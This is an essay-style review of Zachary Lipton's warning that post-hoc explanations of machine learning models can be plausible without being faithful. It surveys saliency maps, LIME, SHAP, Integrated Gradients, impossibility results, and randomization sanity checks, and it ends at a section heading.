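# Lipton's warning that post-hoc explanations of machine learning models can mislead

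## What Lipton wrote about explanations given after the fact

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. After training on many scans with known diagnoses, a model can estimate the probability that a new scan shows a cancerous tumour. People who have to act on that number often ask why the model produced it. A rejected loan applicant may want to know what to change before applying again, or which mistaken premise to contest. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) attributes the demand to a researcher who works with medical data and finds that doctors will not accept a neural network's prediction without an explanation. Interpretability is the usual name for whatever would meet this demand.

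Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a 2016 workshop paper that the term "interpretability" covers several different things. He revised the paper for the magazine ACM Queue as *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018). Both versions divide the field into transparency and post-hoc explanation. A model is transparent if a person can understand the model itself, whether by working through the whole calculation, attaching a meaning to each part, or knowing how the training procedure behaves. A short list of weighted risk factors may be transparent in this sense, but a large neural network usually is not.

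A post-hoc explanation accounts for a trained model's output after the fact and need not show how the model works. Lipton sorts these explanations into text, visualizations, local explanations and examples.

Lipton's worry about post-hoc explanations is easier to state using the terms faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. Lipton uses both ideas in passing without defining them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished them explicitly and criticized many researchers for conflating them. To show how much the two can differ, they imagine a system that explains its answers about a text by highlighting parts of it. The system highlights random content words when its answer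 is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing and would make better decisions with the system's help, although the highlights have nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who could see whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, and they ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of looking for counterexamples. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, Sun (2026) still assesses explanations for faithfulness and plausibility, and adds utility,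 meaning whether an explanation helps its reader achieve a goal.

### Text

Lipton's main example of a text explanation comes from game-playing software. One model, a reinforcement learner, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A second model learns to turn the first model's situation into a sentence about strategy. Training adjusts the second model to make explanations that human players gave as probable as possible. Lipton remarks that the resulting sentences may not describe the first model's decisions faithfully, however plausible they appear.

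He credits this system to Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, which appears to be a mistake. Krening and colleagues built an agent that learns to play Mario Bros. from human advice, such as a tip to jump on enemies, so the explanations come from people rather than the software. Lipton's description fits a different paper from Georgia Tech, *Rationalization* (2017), by Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, which shares two researchers with the first. They asked 12 people to think aloud while playing Frogger, an arcade game of dodging cars and hopping across logs. From the recordings they took 225 pairs of an action and a spoken reason, wrote a grammar that could generate more sentences like these, and trained a translation network on its output.

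The network receives the position before a move, the move, and the position after it, but nothing about how the agent weighed its options. Two agents that made the same move for different reasons would therefore get the same explanation. Ehsan and colleagues chose the word "rationalization" because the sentences need not reflect the agent's true decision process. They report that the network picked the right kind of sentence 69 to 80 percent of the time on three maps, against 17 to 20 percent for always choosing the most common kind. "Right" here means what the grammar of human remarks would produce, so the figure measures agreement with people, not with the agent.

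They then showed 53 adults videos of three robots that behaved identically and differed only in how they expressed themselves. The participants liked the rationalizing robot best, the one that only announced its moves second, and the one that displayed numbers least. One participant felt that the rationalizing robot's remarks gave access to its mind. Jacovi and Goldberg use this type of generator, which is trained on human explanations, as their standard example of a system whose explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful.

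Another of Lipton's examples ties the words more closely to the prediction. Julian McAuley and Jure Leskovec trained a model of product ratings together with a model of the topics in product reviews, using shared hidden factors. They explain why a product suits a customer by listing the top words of the matching topics. The model also uses the factors behind those words to predict ratings, but Lipton notes that others had criticized the practice of interpreting topics by their top words.

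### Visualizations

Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a long list of numbers, called the input's representation at that layer. t-SNE is a technique that plots each input as a dot on a flat page so that inputs with similar representations tend to be close together. A viewer can then look for clusters and guess what the network treats as similar.

Other visualizations start from an image and change it. Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google picked certain units inside an image classifier and altered a picture, step by step, so as to excite those units more strongly. For some units, dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably, Lipton suggests, because the training set contained so many animals. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the same idea to a whole class. Let $S_c(I)$ be the score that the network gives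 to class $c$ for image $I$. Beginning from a blank image, they searched for

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2,$$

an image with a high score for the class, where the second term penalizes extreme pixel values. Training a network means adjusting its weights while the images stay fixed. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

In 2016 Lipton said only that researchers make such pictures "in the hope of" judging qualitatively what a model has learned. By 2018 he had added that discussions of visualization dwell on form and appeal, and that the field still lacks a rigorous standard of correctness. The dog faces illustrate the difficulty. The network's weights do produce them, but viewers must infer from them how the network classifies ordinary photographs, and nothing in the method checks that inference.

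### Local explanations

A local explanation describes a model's behaviour only around one input. Lipton discusses two such methods, saliency maps and LIME. Both are feature attribution methods, which give each part of the input a score for its contribution to the prediction.

Simonyan and colleagues motivate the saliency map with a linear model, whose class score is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$. There the size of each weight in $w_c$ shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but near a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

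$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The vector $w$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the input, which measures how fast the score would rise or fall if each pixel changed a little. For a grey image, the brightness of the map at each pixel is the absolute value of that pixel's entry in $w$. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value in $w$ across the pixel's colour channels. The computation needs a single backward pass through the network and no extra image labels.

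Lipton objects that the map holds only locally: "Once you move a single pixel, you may get a very different saliency map." As a toy example, suppose a score equals the brightness of the brighter of two pixels. At brightness 0.51 and 0.50, the gradient is 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second, so the map marks only the first. If the second pixel is raised to 0.52, the map marks only the second, though the score has risen by just 0.01. Image networks contain many operations that take a maximum in this way. Both maps correctly show the effect of tiny changes, but either would mislead a reader who took it as a general account of which pixels the model uses. Linear models don't have this problem because their weights are the same for every input.

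LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no gradient and no access to the inside of the model. Write $f$ for the model and $x$ for the input. LIME first describes $x$ by a list $x'$ of ones and zeros that a person can read: each entry stands for the presence of a word or, in an image, of a superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many altered copies $z'$ by switching some of the ones to zero, which deletes words or greys out patches. It runs the model on the full version $z$ of each copy and records the output $f(z)$. Finally it fits a linear model $g(z') = w_g \cdot z'$ to those outputs, and counts errors on copies close to the original more heavily than errors on distant ones:

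$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $D$ is a measure of distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy loses weight as it moves away from $x$. The explanation is the model $g$, out of a family $G$ of simple models, that makes the error small while staying simple:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

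The term $\Omega(g)$ measures complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to forbid more than $K$ non-zero weights, so the reader gets a short list. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits of their method. A list of present and absent image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the model responds to the colour of the whole image. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to $x$, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They note that one can measure how well $g$ fits the altered copies and show the user the result.

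The 2016 text describes LIME in a sentence and does not criticize it. In 2018 Lipton added several objections. Unlike saliency maps, LIME has the advantage of working on models without a gradient, yet people mostly apply it to models that have one. He writes that it is then unclear what LIME provides "besides a noisy estimate of the gradient". He adds that how informative the explanation is may depend strongly on how someone chose the superpixels, and that without a rigorously defined objective, nobody can say which settings are correct. The remark about the gradient goes somewhat too far, because greying out whole patches is a large change, and a model can respond to it very differently than to a tiny one. The complaint about settings is harder to answer, because the patches, the distance $D$, the width $\sigma$ and the length $K$ are all free choices in the formulas above, and a different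 choice can produce a different explanation of the same prediction.

### Examples

The last kind of explanation points to similar cases. In 1999, Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed reporting, alongside a prediction, the known cases that the model treats as most similar. For a neural network, this means running every stored case through the network, recording the activations of a hidden layer (a layer between input and output), and finding the $k$ cases whose activations are closest to those of the new input. A doctor might then learn that the model classified a tumour as malignant because the model represents it as similar to certain other tumours. Lipton compares this to doctors citing case studies to support a treatment plan. Researchers had also examined word2vec, a model that learns a list of numbers for each word, by listing the words whose numbers were closest to those of a given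 word.

Lipton raises no doubt about this kind of explanation in 2016 or 2018, but an obvious one is that a list of neighbours does not show what they have in common. Two scans may lie close together because the tumours are alike or because the same machine took both, and a doctor who looks at the list will naturally assume that the tumours are alike.

### The warning and its support

Lipton gathers these doubts near the end of the paper, under a heading about how post-hoc interpretations can mislead. He cautions against embracing them blindly, "especially when optimized to placate subjective demands". In such cases, he writes, someone might optimize an algorithm, deliberately or not, to present plausible but misleading explanations.

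The paragraph is short and leaves most of the reasoning to the reader, but the argument is roughly that a post-hoc explanation can be produced whether or not it matches how the model works, so something else decides which explanations people see. If developers keep the ones that users, customers or regulators like, they select for plausibility, and so favour a pleasing explanation over a faithful one wherever the two differ. A company might do this deliberately to hide an embarrassing model, but a team sincerely trying to improve its satisfaction ratings could also end up presenting misleading explanations.

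Lipton supports his warning with an example from human decisions. He writes that journalists and social scientists have demonstrated that hiring and college admissions decisions attributed to virtues such as leadership or originality often disguise racial or gender discrimination. The only source he cites for this is *Is Harvard unfair to Asian-Americans?* (Mounk, 2014), a New York Times essay about one university. Mounk reports that Asian-American applicants to top schools needed SAT scores about 140 points higher than those of white applicants. The usual defence was that many of them did well on tests but lacked intangible qualities "like originality or leadership", but Mounk found little evidence for this. Mounk also writes that Harvard used similarly vague criteria in the 1920s to keep out Jewish students.

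This is weak evidence. The essay is an opinion piece about admissions, not hiring, and it appeared when universities guarded their admissions data and empirical work was scarce, so "demonstrated" is too strong a word. The comparison between people and models is also loose, since a university may have a motive to conceal how it chooses and a trained model has none. The point about selection still applies to models, because if an audience accepts reasons that sound right, the reasons it is given will come to sound right. The Frogger explainer would have been a closer parallel, since its training rewarded only resemblance to human remarks and its makers had no wish to deceive anyone. That case shows how the misleading explanations Lipton feared can arise, but not how often they do, and Lipton offers no experiment or count to show their frequency.

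Lipton grants that post-hoc explanations can give useful information to practitioners and users even when they shed no light on a model's inner workings. He does not write that they are generally false or that people should stop using them. They also let people explain an opaque model without giving up any accuracy. He observes that humans are interpretable only in this sense, since a person may decide by one process and explain the decision by another. Ribeiro and colleagues show the benefit with a classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 percent accuracy on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have no connection with either subject. A developer who saw this would know not to trust the accuracy figure.

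Lipton asks researchers to set a clear objective for a post-hoc explanation and to provide evidence that the explanation achieves it. He does not recommend transparent models as the solution. He denies that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks, and he warns that demanding transparency can mean giving up predictive power that would benefit patients, for example.

### How the argument changed between 2015 and 2018

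Lipton gave an earlier form of the warning in April 2015, when he was a doctoral student, in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a post on the website KDnuggets. He wrote that simple verbal explanations of complex models "can potentially mislead users", but for a different reason, which was their brevity. His example is a linear model that predicts diabetes from thousands of features. A template sentence could name the few features with the largest effect on a prediction, but if the evidence is spread over a million small contributions, the sentence leaves out nearly all of it. A large weight can also mislead if its feature has the same value for 95 percent of patients. People build complex models to capture patterns that they could not state concisely, so a concise statement may not exist. The post also makes the point about locality. One can trace which inputs would most change a neural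 network's output, but the answer holds only near the given example, and Lipton advises against assuming that it means much.

Lipton first raised the idea that explanations might mislead because someone has tuned them to please people in his 2016 paper, which he presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. Discussing European rules on a right to an explanation, he also asks how anyone could prove such an explanation correct and "not merely appeasing", and leaves the question open. In his closing remarks, he writes that lawmakers must increasingly consider the effects of machine learning, but that researchers and practitioners share the responsibility. The warning itself is about what developers do and what audiences accept, and does not involve lawmakers.

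Lipton dropped both passages from the 2018 version, which ran in the May–June issue of ACM Queue and then, as *The mythos of model interpretability*, in the October issue of Communications of the ACM. He replaced them with a more general criticism of the research field, writing that the literature on text explanations had "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by taking a subjective view and asking people what they prefer. Ehsan and colleagues had done much the same when they asked their 53 participants to rank the robots. Together with the new remarks on visualization and on LIME, this criticism gives the warning a firmer basis than it had in 2016, because it describes a field with no agreed test that would rule out pleasing but unfaithful explanations. Lipton left the warning paragraph almost unchanged, with Mounk's essay still its only reference.

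## Arguments and proofs that a convincing explanation can be wrong

### Two rules that fit the same decisions

Lipton's warning assumes that an explanation can be pleasing but unfaithful to the model without anyone noticing. In an invented example, a court uses a model that looks only at race, labeling all defendants of one race risky and all defendants of another race not risky. Of 100 past defendants, 50 belong to the first race, and all of them have prior arrests. The other 50 belong to the second race, and none of them has. An analyst who cannot see inside the model proposes that it decides by prior arrests. This explanation is wrong, but applying it as a rule reproduces all 100 decisions.

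An explanation's fidelity is the share of the model's predictions that it reproduces. "Decides by prior arrests" and "decides by race" both have a fidelity of 100 percent on the first 100 cases, so those cases can't show which rule the model uses. Then 10 new defendants arrive, five of the first race without arrests and five of the second race with arrests. The race rule correctly predicts all 10 of the model's decisions, and the arrests rule predicts none. Readers who had seen only the first 100 cases and chose by taste would probably choose prior arrests, because a court may reasonably consider arrests and should not consider race.

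Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that such cases exist. Their Theorem 3.1 uses two features, $x_1$, which users want a model to consider, and $x_2$, which they want it to ignore. In the data the two are always equal. The model $B$ and its explanation $E$ are

$$B(x_1,x_2) = \mathbb{I}[x_2 \ge 0], \qquad E(x_1,x_2) = \mathbb{I}[x_1 \ge 0],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Fidelity is $1 - L(E,B)$, where $L(E,B)$ is the expected share of cases, drawn from the data, on which $E$ and $B$ disagree. Since $x_1 = x_2$ in every such case, $L(E,B) = 0$. The explanation is perfect by this measure and names the wrong feature.

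A second theorem covers imperfect correlations, since perfect ones are rare. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the share of cases on which the best imitation of $B$ that avoids the objectionable features differs from $B$. Let $\epsilon_A$ be the fidelity lost by explaining that imitation with acceptable features only. Then some acceptable-looking explanation of $B$ has an error of at most $L(E,B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A$, where $E$ is now the best explanation of any kind. If $L(E,B)$ and $\epsilon_R$ are each 1 percent and $\epsilon_A$ is 0.5 percent, the bound is 3.5 percent, and an audience that tolerates 5 percent error would accept the misleading explanation.

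Lakkaraju and Bastani also built a misleading explanation using the records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail. Their model relied on race and gender, but the explanation cited earlier jail terms and missed court dates instead. It reproduced 98.2 percent of the model's decisions, compared with 98.9 percent for an explanation that included race and gender. Most of the law students who saw the misleading explanation trusted the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani found it by searching for a short explanation that matched the model's decisions. The search excluded race and gender and favored features that the students had said they wanted.

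This is a deliberate version of what Lipton feared, and the fidelity requirement did not prevent it. When many explanations score about equally well on fidelity, the choice among them depends on which one people approve of. A team runs the same search by hand when it drafts several explanations with 98 percent fidelity and keeps the one its users like best.

A fitted rule with high fidelity can conceal a model's use of race, and it can also suggest a use that does not exist. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The fitted model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, replies that COMPAS may not depend on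 race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

### Which other inputs?

Explanations can mislead for reasons other than correlated features. In *"Interpretable" Machine Learning*, the slides for a December 2023 lecture in a machine learning course at Carnegie Mellon, Lipton and Henry Chai point out that the only thing one can say about a model $f$ at an exact input $x$ is its output, $f(x)$. Anything more must describe how $f$ behaves on other inputs. A local explanation therefore depends on which other inputs someone chose and how they summarized the results.

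Even a model with a single rule can have a misleading explanation. Suppose a lender approves every applicant with an income above $50,000 and rejects everyone else. Saliency maps rely on the gradient, which is zero for an applicant who earns $48,000 because a slightly higher or lower income would not change the rejection. This suggests that income didn't matter, even though it is the only thing the lender considers.

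One could instead fit a straight line to the lender's decisions, as LIME does, counting approval as 1 and rejection as 0. With equal weight on all incomes from $28,000 to $68,000, the slope is about 0.037 per $1,000. With incomes from $38,000 to $58,000 it is 0.072, and from $46,000 to $50,000 it is zero again. The lender is the same in all three cases, and each slope correctly summarizes its decisions over that range of incomes, but the applicant can't learn from any of them what to do. The first line passes through 0.45 at $48,000 and reaches 0.5 at about $49,350, so an applicant who took 0.5 as the threshold would earn another $1,350 and be rejected again.

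Someone who knew the lender's rule could pick a sensible range of incomes, but would not need the explanation. This generalizes Lipton's earlier complaint about LIME's settings. Better software cannot find the right range until someone has said what the applicant wants to know.

### SHAP and Integrated Gradients

Two widely used methods try to replace such choices with principles. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the input's features one at a time, and records how much each one moves the expected output. Because the order can matter, SHAP averages over all orders. If $F$ is the set of features and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, feature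 $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties they consider desirable. The scores must add up to the output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, the proof takes the value function $v$ as given, and the choice of $v$ matters.

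In the court model, SHAP's explanation depends on how it calculates the expected output when only some features are known. The model labels half of the past defendants risky, so its average output is 0.5. For a defendant of the first race with prior arrests, its output is 1, meaning risky. One way to calculate the expected output when only arrests are known is to average over past defendants with arrests. They all belong to the first race, so the expected output is already 1, and SHAP gives race and arrests 0.25 each, although the model ignores arrests. The other way is to draw race at random regardless of arrests. The expected output then stays at 0.5, and SHAP gives race 0.5 and arrests 0. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the first way and often approximate it in the second, which is easier to compute. The second gives the better answer here, but it requires running the model on combinations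 of features that no past defendant had.

Lundberg and Lee also present closer agreement with human intuition as an advantage of SHAP. Lipton and Chai classify this as "confirmation bias". Such agreement is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model.

Integrated Gradients addresses the zero gradient directly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, begin with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input on the flat part the gradient is zero, even though the input is responsible for the rise. Their method picks a baseline $x'$, such as an all-black image, moves in a straight line from it to the input $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way:

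$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, but each score depends on the choice of baseline $x'$. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so a black pixel gets a score of zero however much the model relies on it.

The principles used to justify attribution methods do not determine a single answer. For example, suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to the first number, while the Shapley formula behind SHAP attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result seems "somewhat subjective". They had argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable features alike. But Lundstrom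 and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer different sets of principles that do single out the method, but these justify choosing it only if the reader has a reason to want those principles.

### The impossibility theorem

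Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied what a user can infer from feature attribution scores. Their theorem covers every feature attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output over a baseline of one or more inputs. Linearity means that if the model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if the model contained only that feature's effect.

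The theorem is about questions such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's chance of approval. It assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the range in question, and that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bends outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption.

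The proof works because the score also depends on how the model behaves far from the input being explained. For example, two lenders might each use a model that outputs a probability of approval from income alone. Both models give 0.4 to an applicant with $48,000 and average 0.5 over the baseline applicants, but near $48,000 the first model's probability rises with income and the second's falls. With one feature, completeness alone fixes the score at 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 for both models, so nobody can tell them apart by the score. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can construct such pairs for any number of features and any two local behaviours a user might want to tell apart.

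"No better than random guessing" has a precise meaning here. Suppose a user looks at the score and answers "raises" or "lowers". Specificity is the chance of correctly answering "raises" on the hardest model for which that is true, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly answering "lowers" on the hardest model for which that is true. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each. Always answering "raises" gives 1 and 0. The theorem is that

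$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

for any way of turning scores into answers, so the two never add up to more than a guesser achieves. This is a worst-case guarantee over a whole family of models. It does not mean that SHAP scores are random, or that users are wrong half the time about the models they actually meet. A user who knows that a model is close to linear can learn a good deal from them.

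The paper's experiments suggest that the worst case matters in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tables of data and three sets of images, then checked the explanations by varying the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images. The plain gradient is provably reliable about whether the output is sensitive to a feature, for small enough changes to the input. The methods designed to repair the gradient lose this guarantee because they also depend on distant inputs.

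Bilodeau and colleagues cite a practical example of this mistake. Researchers studying cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this inference is invalid in general, though the conclusion may still be true.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then testing it by running the model on chosen inputs. The applicant with $48,000 could have someone resubmit the same application with $49,000, $50,000 and $51,000, and see that only the last succeeds. For the court model, one would change a defendant's race and keep the arrests the same. Harder questions need more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful response to a 10-pixel watermark over 90 percent of the time with no false alarms, provided that the model's output cannot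 change too abruptly. In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion without the theorem, calling the idea of explanations without a purpose the most important misconception in research on explainable AI (XAI). Lipton had asked for a clear objective in 2016. The theorem counts against reading general-purpose scores as answers to specific questions. It does not rule out other post-hoc explanations, such as the answers obtained by querying a model, which are post-hoc because they leave the model's inner workings unknown.

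### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin goes further. For high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, she wants developers to stop explaining opaque models and instead build models that people can understand, which Lipton would call transparent. She argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong about the model in some cases, and a user who cannot tell which ones cannot trust it.

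This argument works against a simple model that stands in for a complicated one across all its inputs, as in the COMPAS dispute, but less well against local explanations. Many neural networks are made of exactly linear pieces, so a linear explanation can be exactly right within one piece without being able to replace the whole network.

Rudin separately objects to explanations that are correct but leave out too much. She shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same. The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

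The rest of Rudin's case depends on whether transparent models are accurate enough. She says she has not yet met a high-stakes problem that needed an opaque one. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors to predict rearrest, but three short rules about age, sex and prior offences are about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 percent in performance. Being able to interpret the results let the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions much more. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. She grants that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that an overly broad rule could drive companies away from useful work.

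Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful features such as age and number of arrests. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to extend the approach to language models, which are a harder case. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters. Just before the output, it passes its internal state through a layer of labelled concepts, so the score of each possible next word is exactly the sum of contributions from concepts and a remainder that no concept accounts for. Its training text also had words masked out, so masking a word to test its effect does not create an unfamiliar kind of input. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10 percent of that of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

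This improves on adding explanations afterwards, but it makes only part of the model transparent. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that a person can understand the whole network, and how it arrives at its concepts remains opaque. They also warn that a label can be incomplete. For example, a concept called "sports" might carry hidden information about gender. Its plausible name would then mislead a reader even though the concept's contribution was numerically exact.

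### Fleisher's defence

Will Fleisher, a philosopher at Georgetown University, defends post-hoc methods in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) against what he calls the rationalization objection. The objection has three premises: the explanation computes something different from the original model, it reproduces the model's outputs imperfectly, and an explanation with both faults probably gives no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because successful scientific models have the same faults.

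Fleisher's main example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they did not interact. Real molecules do interact, yet the law is nearly right under many conditions, and students who learn it understand gases better. The false assumption keeps the law simple, and students learn from it that interactions make little difference under those conditions. Fleisher argues that LIME does the same when it replaces a network with a short linear formula, sets minor features to zero and considers only small changes to the input.

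The comparison with the gas law answers the claim that a simplified explanation cannot help anyone understand a model, but it does less to identify which explanations help. "Decides by prior arrests" is also simple, sets a feature to zero, directs attention to one pattern and fits all 100 past cases, yet the feature it sets to zero drives the decision. Fleisher's own account can explain the failure. He holds that an explanation must convey what would change if someone altered one factor and left the rest alone, and altering a defendant's arrests does not change the decision. The past cases do not reveal this, so someone has to run the model on altered cases. Physicists know when the gas law fails because they have tested it on gases, but users of LIME seldom have a comparable record for the model they are explaining.

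Fleisher admits much of this, noting that different explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction and that good uses of them may be rare at present. He also holds that people have a right to true reasons for decisions about them. Telling a loan applicant that low income was the reason violates that right if something else drove the decision.

Fleisher and Rudin disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Fleisher agrees that there is strong reason to use an interpretable model when it is about as accurate as a black box. Rudin's argument is most convincing for bail and credit, where the data are often simple and the people affected are owed reasons. Fleisher's is most convincing for a developer who treats an explanation as a hypothesis about a model and can test it. He cites the case of a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

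### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a model to learn about the phenomenon it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even an accurate model with a faithful explanation does not justify conclusions about how the phenomenon works. Accuracy measures how well the model's outputs match real outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model reaches its outputs in the way the outcomes arise in the world.

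In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The networks did rely on these markers, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers predicted infection only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. A doctor who took the highlighted regions for signs of disease would have been misled, even though the maps correctly showed that the networks used the markers.

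Testing at new hospitals revealed that error, but it might not reveal every such error. Oh and Jin suppose that patients' positioning correlates with the disease in every population that anyone can test. A model that uses positioning would then make the same predictions in all of them as a model that uses signs of disease, and more testing of that kind could not distinguish the two. As with race and prior arrests, the correlation hides a mismatch, but here the mismatch is between what the model uses and the disease it is supposed to detect. Transparent models have this problem too, because a formula can be readable and still rely on positioning instead of signs of disease.

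Oh and Jin still accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, which scientists must then support with independent theory or experiments. Such tests are harder to arrange than tests of a model. Anyone with access to the court model can enter a defendant whose race and arrest record don't fit the usual pattern, but a researcher who wants an image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one has to alter an existing image or find a ward that positions all its patients alike.

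## Tests of explanations against the models they explain

### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

Anyone with full access to a model can test an explanation by changing the model, as well as its inputs, and seeing whether the explanation changes too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with image classifiers. Visual appeal had often guided the design of saliency methods, but their paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, notes that a simple edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, produces pictures much like some saliency maps.

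For their weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down until nothing the network had learned remained. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal. For the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. This network could only guess on new images. If a method draws similar maps for both networks, its maps cannot explain how the original network connects images with their correct labels.

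The plain gradient and GradCAM, which marks broad regions of an image using the gradient at a layer near the output, passed both tests. Guided BackProp failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. It computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided BackProp maps, also failed.

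Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In its maps of a photographed bird, the outline remained visible after several groups of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores became random almost at once. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which keeps the image visible in the map. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed this effect and found that conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report that Integrated Gradients passes the weight test if signed scores are compared. But a person looking at the maps could easily mistake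 a randomized network for a trained one.

### Objections to the randomization tests

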